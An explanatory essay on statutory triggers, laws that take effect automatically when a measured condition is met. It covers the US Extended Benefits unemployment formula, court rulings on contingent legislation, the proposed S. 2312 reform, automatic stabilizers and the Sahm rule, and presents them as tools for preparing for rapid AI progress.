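# Laws that act automatically when a measured condition is met, and their use in preparing for rapid AI progress

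## What a statutory trigger is and why a legislature would use one

Extended Benefits, a federal-state unemployment programme, starts and stops paying without a vote by any legislature. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, an American state must pay thirteen extra weeks of benefit to workers who have used up their regular unemployment benefit when the state's insured unemployment rate, averaged over the past thirteen weeks, is at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years. The extra weeks stop when the rate drops below either threshold.

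A statutory trigger is a provision under which a stated legal consequence takes effect when a stated condition is met, without a new vote. Legislatures have used triggers to cut budgets and to make regulators close failing banks, and in 2021 Germany used one to shut schools. Some legal scholars and lawmakers now propose triggers for artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that AI could change an economy faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

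### The parts of a trigger

The indicator is the measured quantity that determines when the law acts. For Extended Benefits, it is the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people eligible for regular benefits as a share of the workers whom the insurance covers. Workers who exhaust their regular benefits and move to an extension programme are no longer counted, so this rate can fall while more familiar measures of unemployment rise. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* explains that the extra weeks of benefits can therefore end just when workers need them most. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a study for Congress, compared this indicator with the unemployment rate of the whole population. It found that triggers using the broader rate, at the levels in then-recent legislation, reached substantially more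 of the workers who had exhausted their regular benefits.

The threshold is the value at which the trigger fires, here 5%. The 120% test is a lookback, which compares the indicator with its own past values. It keeps a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits indefinitely, but it can also deny them to a state in a long slump. If the rate was 8% in both previous years, a state now at 9% fails the test because it needs 9.6%.

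Some laws add a persistence rule, which requires the indicator to stay past the threshold for a set time before anything happens. Extended Benefits gets much the same effect from its thirteen-week average, but averaging delays the response. If the weekly rate jumps from 3% to 8% and stays there, the average reaches 5% in the sixth week. If the rate jumps only to 5.5%, the average takes eleven weeks. Officials must then publish the figure and pay the benefits. The response lag is the whole interval from when the indicator actually crosses the threshold to the law's first effect. A trigger avoids the months that a bill spends in committee and on the floor, but people still need just as much time to count, certify and pay.

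Someone has to certify that the condition has been met. For unemployment benefits, this is routine work with claims records; under other laws, a president makes a judgement about a foreign government. Certification starts a response whose size the legislature has fixed in advance. The rule that ends the response is called the off-condition. Without one, the response continues until the legislature passes another law.

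Finally, overrides are later laws that suspend, postpone or cancel the response. An override can repeal the trigger, but it can also exempt one group, delay the effect for a year, or quietly change the formula. Congress changed the formula for Extended Benefits when it allowed states to use a three-year lookback, an option it later extended to the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. An official can get a similar result without a new law by delaying certification.

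A trigger can fire when the problem is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is present (a missed alarm). Most design choices that reduce one error increase the other. A lower threshold catches more real downturns but also fires on more temporary blips. Averaging the data over a longer period filters out the blips but delays the response to real downturns.

### Four devices that go by the same name

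Some taxes and benefits vary continuously. A progressive income tax takes a smaller share from a household whose earnings fall, even if nobody has declared a recession. Economists count such rules among the automatic stabilizers, the taxes and benefits that cushion a downturn without new legislation. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany calls continuous rules sliding scales, and his examples include a tax on the wealthy that rises as income inequality widens. A small error in the measurement produces a small error in the tax, so nobody gains much by slightly altering the measurement.

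A programme that switches on at a threshold creates an abrupt cutoff. In the opening example, a jobless worker gets no extra weeks of benefits when the rate is 4.9% and thirteen when it is 5%. Because a tenth of a point can be worth a great deal of money, the choice of who measures the rate is political.

Some statutory triggers are penalties meant to force a bargain. They are written like any other threshold rule, but legislators hope they never take effect. Congress has repeatedly threatened itself with sequestration, automatic across-the-board cuts to federal spending, expecting that both parties would sooner agree on a budget. A penalty that never takes effect may have worked as intended, so it needs a different test from an unemployment programme, which has failed if it stays off through a deep recession.

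The weakest triggers only require an official to report or propose something. For example, US law requires the President to send Congress a proposal when official forecasts of Medicare's finances cross a set threshold, but Congress does not have to pass it. Such a trigger can put a subject on the agenda, but it does not decide anything in advance.

### Why decide in advance, and what it costs

The plainest reason to use a trigger is speed. Skladany argues that problems become harder to stop as they grow, because more people are involved, they depend more on one another, and a remedy takes more resources. He also warns that when regulation comes late, a new set of billionaires is ready to capture it.

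That warning also points to a political reason. Before a change arrives, a legislator cannot tell whether her constituents will gain or lose from it, so a rule that compensates losers serves as insurance. Once the winners are known, they have both the money and the motive to oppose such a rule. Lawmakers do not have to agree on a prediction, either. They could pass one set of measures for mounting job losses, such as supplementary unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, and another for job growth, such as better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Skladany hopes that drafting both branches would also make politicians think harder about each.

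His remaining argument is predictability, since AI developers would know beforehand which rules apply at which point. But he also counts it as an advantage that legislators could amend the rules at any time, which weakens this argument. A company can plan around a schedule only as far as it trusts later legislators not to change it.

The drawback of a statutory trigger is that legislators must choose the indicator, the threshold and the response in advance, when they know least. For unemployment, they can use decades of data to check when a 5% threshold would have been met in past recessions. They have no such record for a development without precedent. Skladany suggests, for example, that a law could ban training data about human behavioural weaknesses once models reach "a predetermined AI benchmark". Somebody would have to choose, years ahead, a benchmark that would still measure the danger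 when models reached it. The response can also be wrong. Thirteen more weeks of benefit suit a worker whose job will come back, but do little for one whose occupation has disappeared.

### The legal footing in the United States

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so a law that takes effect only when the President announces that a condition has been met raises the question of whether the President made the law. The Constitution Annotated (2017), the official commentary on the Constitution, treats this as the problem of contingent legislation, in which Congress provides that a statute will revive, lapse or change, or that a new rule will take effect, once an executive officer finds certain facts.

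The Supreme Court faced this problem early. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France both interfered with neutral American shipping, and in 1809 Congress banned imports from both. When that act expired on May 1, 1810, Congress replaced it with a conditional offer, backed by a penalty to force a bargain. If either country stopped violating American neutral commerce before March 3, 1811, and the President certified this by proclamation, the other would have three months to do the same, or the ban would revive against it alone.

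On November 2, 1810, Madison declared in *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France* that France had complied. Britain did not follow, and the ban revived on February 2, 1811. The brig *Aurora* had left Liverpool in mid-December, three days after news of the proclamation reached the port, and arrived in New Orleans in February, where officials seized her cargo. The claimant's lawyer argued that Congress could not transfer its power to the President, and that no merchant could have known before February 2 whether the ban would apply, because Britain might have given way on the last day. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813), finding no reason why Congress should not revive an act "either expressly or conditionally".

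The finding in this case was wrong, and the trigger took effect anyway. France went on seizing American ships under the decrees that Madison had declared revoked. Madison had made a similar mistake in April 1809, when he proclaimed, after an agreement with the British envoy, that Britain had given way. He had to withdraw that proclamation when London disowned the agreement. The justices ruled on whether Congress could make a law depend on a finding, but did not examine whether the finding was correct. A month after the ban revived, Congress changed the scheme by ordering the ban into force directly and exempting American-owned ships and goods that had left British ports before February 2.

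Later cases gave the reasoning that the justices of 1813 had left out. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty, but required the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this provision in *Field v. Clark* (1892). It reasoned that Congress had legislated when it named the condition and set the duties that would follow, and that the President only determined whether the condition had been met. The majority also borrowed a Pennsylvania court's argument that a legislature without the power to make laws depend on future events could not deal wisely with "things future and impossible to fully know".

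Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller disagreed with the majority about the tariff provision. They accepted the law of 1810 because it defined the event that triggered it. In their view, the act of 1890 gave the President lawmaking power by letting him decide what counted as fair and how long the suspension should last. They lost, but their distinction is still useful for drafting triggers. A trigger tied to a published unemployment rate would satisfy even their objection, while a duty that began whenever an official deemed an AI system too dangerous would be more like the tariff of 1890.

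By 1922 Congress was writing something close to a complete modern trigger. The Tariff Act of that year directed the President to adjust duties to equalize the costs of production at home and abroad. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate and hear interested parties. A new rate took effect thirty days after the President proclaimed it and could not differ from the statutory rate by more than 50%. The President had to change or end it when the cost difference changed or ended. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the maximum allowed, and an importer sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), holding that Congress may let an executive decide when a law takes effect if the timing depends on future conditions, provided that Congress lays down "an intelligible principle" for the official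 to follow.

That test still applies. The National Constitution Center notes that in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court repeated that legislative power belongs to the legislature alone, but that in practice it has allowed a great deal of delegation. The Constitution Annotated counts only two occasions on which the Court found an unconstitutional delegation to a public body, both in 1935 and involving discretion that the justices considered unbounded. A numerical threshold leaves about as little discretion as an instruction can. Congress has less freedom in choosing who certifies that the threshold has been met, because under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it cannot give part of the execution of a law to an officer it can remove.

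Congress also cannot make a trigger permanent. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about drug sentences, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the old rule that one Congress cannot bind the next, which remains free to repeal an earlier statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it. The case involved an 1871 statute under which old penalties survive a repeal unless the new act expressly provides otherwise. The Court said that a later Congress could override even this requirement by implication, if its intention was plain. A clause in a trigger forbidding amendment would therefore have no legal force against a later act of Congress, so any protection a trigger has is political.

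### Why AI raises the question

Some researchers expect AI systems to do more and more of AI research, so that each generation helps build the next one sooner and very large changes arrive within the year or two that a bill can take to pass. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). Others expect slower progress, and a slow spread through the economy after that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert placed artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines it as a system better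 than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Part of the gap between the two forecasts arises because they concern different events, but a legislature cannot plan for both by waiting. A well-made trigger does little harm if progress is slow, because it sits unused, and it saves the time a bill would have taken if progress is fast, provided that legislators chose an indicator that registers the change and that the response takes effect in less time than the change takes.

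## Extended unemployment benefits in the United States since 1970

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 so that unemployment benefits would be extended automatically in a recession, without a new act. It has still passed emergency extensions for every recession since, except the short one of 1980, mainly because of the programme's formula and the way Congress split the cost between the federal government and the states.

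### The formula

Under the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, either of two unemployment rates can trigger extra weeks of benefits. State agencies calculate the insured unemployment rate from their claims records and from employment figures that leave out the two most recent quarters. The total unemployment rate comes from a monthly federal survey and includes people who are looking for work but draw no benefits. In 2013, an average of only 26% of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014).

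Every state must use the first rule in this table. The others are optional, but a state that adopts the 6.5% rule also gets the 8% rule.

| Indicator | Threshold | Lookback | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (mandatory) | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same thirteen weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, three-month average (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same three months in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
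| Total rate, three-month average (with the 6.5% option) | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | Up to 20 |

A worker gets 13 weeks of extended benefits or half of his regular entitlement, whichever is less, so a state with short regular benefits also has short extensions. Florida and North Carolina paid regular benefits for at most 12 weeks in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, a brief by the advocacy group NELP. A worker there could get at most six extra weeks under the standard rule.

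Payments begin in the third week after a state first meets one of its conditions for extended benefits, and end in the third week after it first meets none of them. An extension lasts at least 13 weeks, and the state must then wait another 13 before it can start a new one. Recipients must have worked the equivalent of 20 full-time weeks, have to search actively for a job and may not turn down suitable work. The federal government pays half the cost and the state pays the rest.

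The lookback causes the most trouble. Suppose a state's insured rate was 4.6% two years ago and 5.4% last year, and is still 5.4% this year. The state passes the 5% test but fails the 120% test, because its current rate is 108% of the 5.0% average for the two previous years. It would need a rate of 6.0% to pass. The extra weeks stop, although the share of workers claiming benefits is as high as it was a year ago.

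The optional 6% rule would not help this state. The total-rate rule is more lenient because the state can choose the better of two comparison years, but it only delays the same result. If the total rate jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there, then for two years the state can compare its current rate with a period when the rate was 5%. After that, the rate in both comparison years is also 9%, and the benefits end.

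The lookback may have begun mainly as a way to avoid the cost of seasonally adjusting each state's weekly claims, according to research cited by Bell, Hedin and colleagues in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. Comparing this January with earlier Januaries removes the effect of winter layoffs without that adjustment. It also means the lookback tests whether unemployment is still rising rather than whether it is high.

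### The tightening of 1981 and its consequences

The original programme started more easily. A state qualified with an insured rate of 4% if it also met the 120% test. From 1972, a national trigger also took effect when the insured rate for the whole country stayed at 4.5% or more for three consecutive months, according to the *Chronology of Federal Unemployment Compensation Laws* (2013). States could later choose a rule that didn't require the 120% test. The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Compensation Amendments* (1980) gives the threshold for this rule as an insured rate of exactly 5%, and the committee wanted to let states choose a higher figure.

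Congress then tightened the programme in the budget acts of 1980 and 1981, abolishing the national trigger and raising the mandatory threshold from 4% to 5% and the optional one from 5% to 6%. The sources differ on which act did what. The Congressional Research Service dates the end of the national trigger to the 1980 act, but *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists the trigger as in force until 1981 and the higher state thresholds as starting in 1982.

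In the same round of changes, Congress stopped counting people on Extended Benefits in the insured unemployment rate. The same amount of unemployment now produced a lower rate, so the tightening was in effect larger than one percentage point. Bell and colleagues quote an assessment that the changes together "very nearly disabled the program".

The insured unemployment rate also became a weaker indicator without any further change in the law, because a smaller share of unemployed people were drawing benefits. This was partly because the workforce had changed and partly because states were short of money. In 1993 Congress gave states the option of triggering extended benefits when the total unemployment rate reached 6.5%, but with a lookback, which compares the current rate with earlier years. By 1994 a federal Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation had concluded that the insured rate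 was no longer a reliable guide to a state's economy. It recommended the 6.5% rule without a lookback, because lookbacks started the benefits too late and ended them too soon.

A state can also lower its own insured unemployment rate by tightening eligibility or cutting the number of weeks of benefits. Fewer people are then claiming at any moment, so the state is less likely to reach 5% in a recession. Equitable Growth's *An Unemployment Insurance modernization bill now before the U.S. Senate* reports that ten states halved their maximum weeks after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. It also reports that only 2% of the people who received unemployment insurance between 1986 and 2023 did so through Extended Benefits.

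Congress filled the gap with temporary programmes in 1982, 1991, 2002 and 2008, as it had in 1971 and 1974. Most came late. Congress enacted the 1991 programme eight months after the recession ended, but unemployment kept rising for another eight months, so the money was still useful when it arrived. Some delay is unavoidable, because the economists who date American recessions often announce the start of a recession three months or more after it begins.

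A simple trigger might have extended benefits sooner than Congress did. The Congressional Research Service tested a rule from a House bill of January 2008, which would have extended benefits once the number of unemployed people was at least one million higher than a year earlier. In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007, that condition was met three to five months after the recession began, while Congress's own extensions took effect after four to fourteen months. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because the bill's drafters had already seen two of the three recessions when they chose the figure.

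### States and the federal share

A state that adopts the total-rate rule agrees to pay more for benefits in the years when its tax revenue is falling. In early 2009 only 12 states had the rule. That February Congress took over the full cost of most Extended Benefits, under a provision later extended to the end of 2013, and 26 more states and the District of Columbia adopted the rule in response, according to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman, 2021).

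Mastri, Vroman and colleagues (2016), in *States' Decisions to Adopt Unemployment Compensation Provisions*, found that full federal funding led almost every state that would have qualified under the rule to adopt it. In their survey, 21 of 25 adopting states named the federal money as a primary reason. Five of the ten states that explained why they had not adopted the rule thought that it would not have started their benefits anyway. The researchers estimated that states that adopted the rule after the 2009 act accounted for more than two-thirds of all first payments of Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012.

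When the federal money ended, most of these states dropped the total-rate rule. Only ten states had it just before the pandemic, according to Bell and colleagues. Congress again offered full funding for certain periods in 2020 and 2021, and several legislatures passed the rule, repealed it and passed it again as the funding started and stopped. About half of the states had it in March 2021. That month, People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) found five others (Arizona, Hawaii, Louisiana, Maryland and Mississippi) where workers had no Extended Benefits solely because the state had not adopted the rule.

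Before the permanent programme existed, Congress offered states interest-free loans in 1958 to pay for up to thirteen extra weeks of unemployment benefits. *All Special Extended Benefit Programs* lists only 17 participating states. In 1961 Congress paid for a similar extension with a federal payroll tax instead.

### The emergency extensions of 2008 to 2013

Congress enacted Emergency Unemployment Compensation in 2008, seven months after the recession began, which was earlier than it had typically acted in past recessions. The programme was fully federally funded and, for much of 2010 to 2012, offered up to 53 weeks of benefits, depending on the state's total unemployment rate. A worker in one of the worst-hit states could draw a total of 99 weeks of benefits, made up of 26 regular weeks, 53 emergency weeks and 20 weeks of Extended Benefits. The emergency programme had paid out $230 billion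 by the end of 2013, compared with $29.5 billion for Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2013.

Because the programme was temporary, Congress had to keep renewing it, which took 11 separate acts. Congress missed the deadline three times in 2010 alone, once by seven weeks. Claimants normally stopped filing when the programme lapsed and had to apply again when it resumed, so state agencies learned to tell people to keep filing claims during a lapse. Congdon and Vroman report that the agencies found this hard to explain.

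Extended Benefits needed no renewal, but it could stop by itself while unemployment was still high. By late 2010, the lookback was about to end the extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment had stopped rising but had not fallen much. In December 2010, Congress therefore introduced a three-year lookback, though each state had to amend its own law to use it.

Even with a third year to compare against, a state could lose Extended Benefits while its unemployment was still high. California's began in March 2009, when its total unemployment rate was 9.7%, and ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9%. To pass the 110% test, California needed a comparison period with a rate of 9.9% or less, and it no longer had one. Nearly 100,000 people lost their benefits. The insured rate, at 3.89%, was also too low to keep the programme going. Bell and colleagues calculate that it would have been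 about 7.56%, above the 6% threshold, if the state had been allowed to count people on extensions.

When both programmes stopped, unemployment was still well above normal in much of the country. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* counted the states that would have kept extended benefits under a rule ending them only when unemployment fell to a set threshold. With a 6% threshold, benefits would have continued in 27 states in 2014 and seven in 2016. With a 5% threshold, the numbers would have been 37 and 21.

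### The pandemic

In 2020 the insured unemployment rate rose so fast that the lookback hardly mattered, and every state except South Dakota started Extended Benefits. In March 2020 Congress also created a separate federal extension, which offered 13 extra weeks at first, then 24 and eventually 53.

The new federal extension interfered with Extended Benefits because workers who moved to it were no longer counted in the insured unemployment rate. In Minnesota, Extended Benefits ended in December 2020 because the official insured rate had dropped to 4.80%. Including people on extensions, the rate was 7.41% and rising. The state paid Extended Benefits to 25,302 people in the final week.

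Bell and colleagues found that the programme had ended early, as in Minnesota, in 32 states and territories by late March 2021. At least 314,841 people there had been using it. They could not say how many of these people were left without benefits, because Congress had lengthened the federal extension again and many could move back to it. Niskanen Center's *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits* argues that the federal extension is why the failure attracted so little attention. If Congress did not act in a recession, workers in the same position would have no second programme to move to.

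### What longer benefits do to job search and spending

The main objection to extending benefits is that people may search less hard or wait longer for a better offer. Acosta and colleagues surveyed American studies of individual workers, corrected an error in an earlier survey, and estimated that offering benefits for 10% longer lengthens the average recipient's unemployment by 3.3% to 4.9% (an elasticity of 0.33 to 0.49).

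The effect on a whole economy could be smaller than the effect on individual workers, because if one worker turns down a job, another may take it, and the unemployed spend their benefits quickly, which supports other people's jobs. It could also be larger, because workers with longer benefits can hold out for higher wages, and employers may then advertise fewer vacancies. The effect is difficult to measure because benefits lengthen when unemployment is high. In a simple comparison, unemployment caused by a recession would look like an effect of the benefits.

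Most studies of the Great Recession found that extending benefits raised unemployment only slightly. Jesse Rothstein compared workers who faced different extensions and estimated that the two programmes together had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in January 2011, when it was about 9%. Most of that came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up, which raises measured unemployment without any loss of jobs. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis used errors in the official unemployment figures, which statisticians later revised. Because the length of an extension depended on the original figures, some states had received more weeks than their true rate justified. The three economists estimated that extending benefits from 26 weeks to 99 raised unemployment by at most 0.3 points.

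Johnston and Mas studied Missouri, which cut 16 weeks of benefits in 2011, and found that benefits had a much larger effect, as did Hagedorn, Karahan, Manovskii and Mitman. Later researchers found that the Hagedorn result changes with the specification, the data source and the period. The studies that found smaller effects have weaknesses too. Statistical agencies use later data to revise earlier unemployment figures, so the "errors" that Chodorow-Reich and his colleagues relied on may partly reflect later events, which could make the effect of benefits look too small.

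Acosta and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They reconstructed the trigger rules and real-time figures for every state back to 1976. They then compared states in similar economic condition that met the same trigger conditions, but where only some had adopted the optional triggers that provided extra weeks. Where benefits lasted less than 60 weeks, thirteen more weeks raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points. Where benefits were already longer than that, the estimate was -0.03, effectively zero, because few people stay unemployed long enough for an eightieth week to affect their decisions. Most studies of the Great Recession had examined benefits that were already very long, and so found little effect.

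The larger estimate is the relevant one for Extended Benefits because, without an emergency act, the programme adds its thirteen weeks to a base of about 26. In a state with three million workers, 0.28 percentage points is 8,400 more people unemployed. The method assumes that states did not adopt the options just as their own unemployment was about to change direction, and a check for unusual trends before adoption found no significant ones. The estimates cover only effects within states, so they leave out any response by the central bank.

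The case for longer benefits is that they sustain spending and reduce hardship. Congdon and Vroman cite Vroman's earlier estimate that unemployment insurance closed about two-fifths of the shortfall in national output caused by the Great Recession, and that the extensions accounted for just under half of that effect. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer estimated that the extensions prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013. Rothstein and Valletta followed households whose benefits ran out and found that their poverty rate rose by 13 percentage points.

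Estimates of how much economic growth each dollar of benefits produces are less well supported. Mark Zandi of Moody's Economy.com estimated that a dollar of extended benefits produces $1.64 in growth, near the top of the policies he compared. The Congressional Research Service points out that he didn't explain his method, except to say that the figures came from his firm's model. NELP uses a higher figure, $1.90.

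### S. 2312 and the objections to it

In 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues introduced S. 2312, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which would replace most of the formula from January 2027. Thirteen extra weeks would begin in a state when any of these conditions held:

- the state's total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 5.5%;
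- the national total rate, averaged in the same way, is at least 5.5%;
- the national average is at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the preceding 12 months, a test close to the Sahm rule for detecting recessions;
- the state's insured rate is at least 5%, with people on Extended Benefits included in the count and no lookback.

The maximum would rise to 26 weeks at a total unemployment rate of 6.5%, to 39 weeks at 7.5% and to 52 weeks at 8.5%. The federal government would permanently pay the whole cost, so states would no longer adopt and repeal the rules depending on who was paying. Workers with unused weeks could keep drawing them for up to six months after their state's extension ended. The bill would also exempt the payments from automatic federal budget cuts.

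Under the new rules, California would have offered 52 weeks of Extended Benefits in May 2012, when it offered none. Moving the long-term unemployed to Extended Benefits would no longer lower the insured rate. However, the bill does not count people on separate emergency programmes, such as the one in 2020, so the rate would still have left out the Minnesota workers on that programme.

Without the lookback, a state whose unemployment rate is normally 5.6% would pay extended benefits all the time. The national triggers would also extend benefits in states with plenty of jobs, because many recessions are mainly regional. The Congressional Research Service had noted this drawback of national triggers years earlier.

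The test for a rise of 0.5 points has a different problem, because it can trigger benefits when unemployment is low. If the national rate went from 3.5% to 4.0%, the extra weeks would begin everywhere. They would end only once the three-month average had fallen for at least two consecutive months, was below 5.5%, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired. A rate that settled at 4.1% would meet the last two conditions immediately but not the first, so benefits could continue until the average fell for two consecutive months.

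The sponsors' summary, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025), does not estimate the bill's cost. The two extension programmes together cost more than $250 billion during and after the Great Recession, which suggests the scale of spending in a deep downturn. Some of that would not be new spending, because Congress has usually passed an emergency extension eventually. But under the bill the money would be spent without a vote, including in mild downturns when Congress might have chosen to spend less.

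Martin Feldstein, an economist who testified to the Senate in 2008, objected that benefits beyond 26 weeks encourage people to delay going back to work. The findings of Acosta and colleagues make this objection stronger against S. 2312 than against the extensions of 2010, because the bill would add weeks early, to a short existing duration of benefits, and at unemployment rates where jobs are easier to find. It would also remove the federal definition of an active job search for Extended Benefits and let each state apply its own, while the federal government paid for every week. Supporters can answer that a worker who runs out of benefits in a weak labour market may not find a job any sooner. Wyden introduced another bill on the subject in October 2026, and the AI developer Anthropic has also proposed reforming the trigger.

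## Automatic stabilizers and payments triggered by recession

Ordinary taxes and benefits give American households far more automatic help in a recession than Extended Benefits does. These taxes and benefits change with each household's income and don't depend on a national threshold. Since 2007 several economists have proposed adding payments that would begin when employment fell or unemployment rose by a set amount.

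### How taxes and benefits cushion a loss of income

Suppose a couple earn $5,000 and $3,000 a month, and their combined income is taxed at 10% on the first $4,000 and 25% on the rest. They pay $1,400 and keep $6,600. If the lower earner loses her job and gets a tax-free unemployment benefit of half her old wage, their tax drops to $650 and they have $5,850 to spend. Their earnings have fallen by $3,000 but their disposable income by only $750, so the tax and the benefit together have absorbed 75% of the loss.

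A third of that cushion comes from lower taxes. The couple's average tax rate falls from 17.5% to 13% because the income they lost had been taxed in the higher bracket. A flat tax of 17.5% would have saved them $525 instead of $750. Without the unemployment benefit, the tax system would absorb a quarter of the loss.

Means-tested benefits also work this way. Britain's Universal Credit, a monthly payment to people on low incomes, shrinks by 55 pence for every pound a recipient earns, so a worker whose earnings drop by £100 gets £55 more. *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the British tax agency supplies current wage data so that officials can adjust most payments automatically. Claims rose from nearly 3 million in February 2020 to nearly 6 million a year later, and the department in charge handled the increase without major changes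 to its systems.

### How much of a shock they absorb

*Automatic Fiscal Stabilisers* (Maravalle and Rawdanowicz, 2020) estimates that automatic stabilizers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offset an average of about 60% of a fall in household market income in the first year. The share is around 80% in Germany and the Netherlands and below 40% in Spain, the Slovak Republic, Japan and Greece. These estimates come from a stylized scenario for 23 countries in the companion study *How effective are automatic fiscal stabilisers in the OECD countries?*, which found that direct taxes offset more of the fall than either social benefits or social security contributions.

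GAO places the United States near the middle of this range. Brookings, summarising the 2019 book *Recession Ready*, calls American stabilizers relatively small by international standards. That claim is broader than the OECD figure, which covers only household income and one kind of shock.

Automatic stabilizers increase the government's deficit in a downturn. In the average OECD country, the budget balance worsens by about 0.5% of GDP for every 1% by which output falls short of what the economy could produce. A 4% shortfall therefore adds about 2% of GDP to the deficit without a vote. The figure is below 0.4% in Korea and about 0.66% in Denmark.

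*Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession and the COVID Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) collects Congressional Budget Office estimates for the United States. Between 2009 and 2012, stabilizers cut federal revenue by roughly $600 billion and raised spending by roughly $500 billion, a total equal to about 7% of one year's pre-crisis output. They added another $700 billion to deficits from 2013 to 2017, when most policymakers had lost interest in stimulus. In 2020 and 2021 they provided only about $450 billion, while Congress approved more than ten times as much.

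Sheiner and Ng, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), found a more even split over four decades. They attribute roughly half of the stabilizing effect of American fiscal policy to automatic changes and half to new laws. States and cities work against this stabilization because nearly all states have to aim for a balanced budget. According to the Peterson Foundation, Sheiner and Ng also found that cuts by state and local governments fully offset those governments' own automatic stabilizers between 1980 and 2018.

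Legislators can weaken a stabilizer without meaning to, since these taxes and benefits exist for other purposes. The American tax reforms of the 1980s lowered top rates and cut the number of brackets from 16 to four. Maravalle and Rawdanowicz cite an estimate that the reforms halved how much the income tax smoothed household consumption. In most OECD countries, though, they found that the strength of stabilizers had changed little or moderately over two decades.

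### The Sahm rule and automatic payments

Some countries already adjust benefits to the state of the economy by formula. Every month, Canada calculates a three-month average unemployment rate for each of 62 regions and uses it to set how long benefits last, how much they pay and how many hours a claimant must have worked to qualify. Australia, Denmark and Switzerland tie spending on job-search help and training to the economic cycle, according to a column by OECD economists on VoxEU.

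In December 2007, Martin Feldstein proposed that Congress pass a stimulus immediately but have it take effect only if employment fell over a three-month period. Douglas Elmendorf and Jason Furman examined a stricter version, in which the three-month change in employment had to be negative for three consecutive months. This version would have avoided some very brief periods of stimulus in the past, but it would also have started later in real recessions.

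Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, used the unemployment rate instead. Her rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the national rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months.

The unemployment figures for July 2024 triggered the rule. The rate was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. This was 0.53 percentage points higher than the lowest three-month average of the preceding year, 3.60%, and above the threshold. If the rate had stayed at 4.1% in July, the difference would have been 0.47 points and the rule would not have triggered.

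The 12-month window makes the rule insensitive to slow change. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would be two points higher after five years, yet the indicator would never reach 0.50.

In *Direct stimulus payments to individuals*, Sahm (2019) proposed using the rule to start payments to households, because consumer spending makes up about 70% of spending in the American economy and slows markedly in recessions. When the rule signalled a recession, the government would send lump sums totalling 0.7% of GDP to individuals at every income level. Further annual payments would follow only in a severe recession, once unemployment had risen by a total of at least 2.0 percentage points. Sahm described the first payment as a quick defence and the later ones as a commitment to continue support.

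A single payment of fixed size needs no rule for when to stop, and it limits the cost of a false alarm. But the first payment would be the same size in a mild recession as in a deep one. In 2025 GAO still listed automatic direct payments among the options open to Congress.

### The false alarm of 2024

Fortune (2024) reported that the rule had signalled every American recession since 1970, with two false positives. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which uses the figures available at the time, rose from 0.30 in March 2024 to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July. It stayed above the threshold in August and September, then fell to 0.43 in October.

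No recession followed. As of GAO's June 2025 report, the most recent American recession was in 2020. According to the House Budget Committee (2026), growth averaged 2.5% a year over the first three quarters of 2025.

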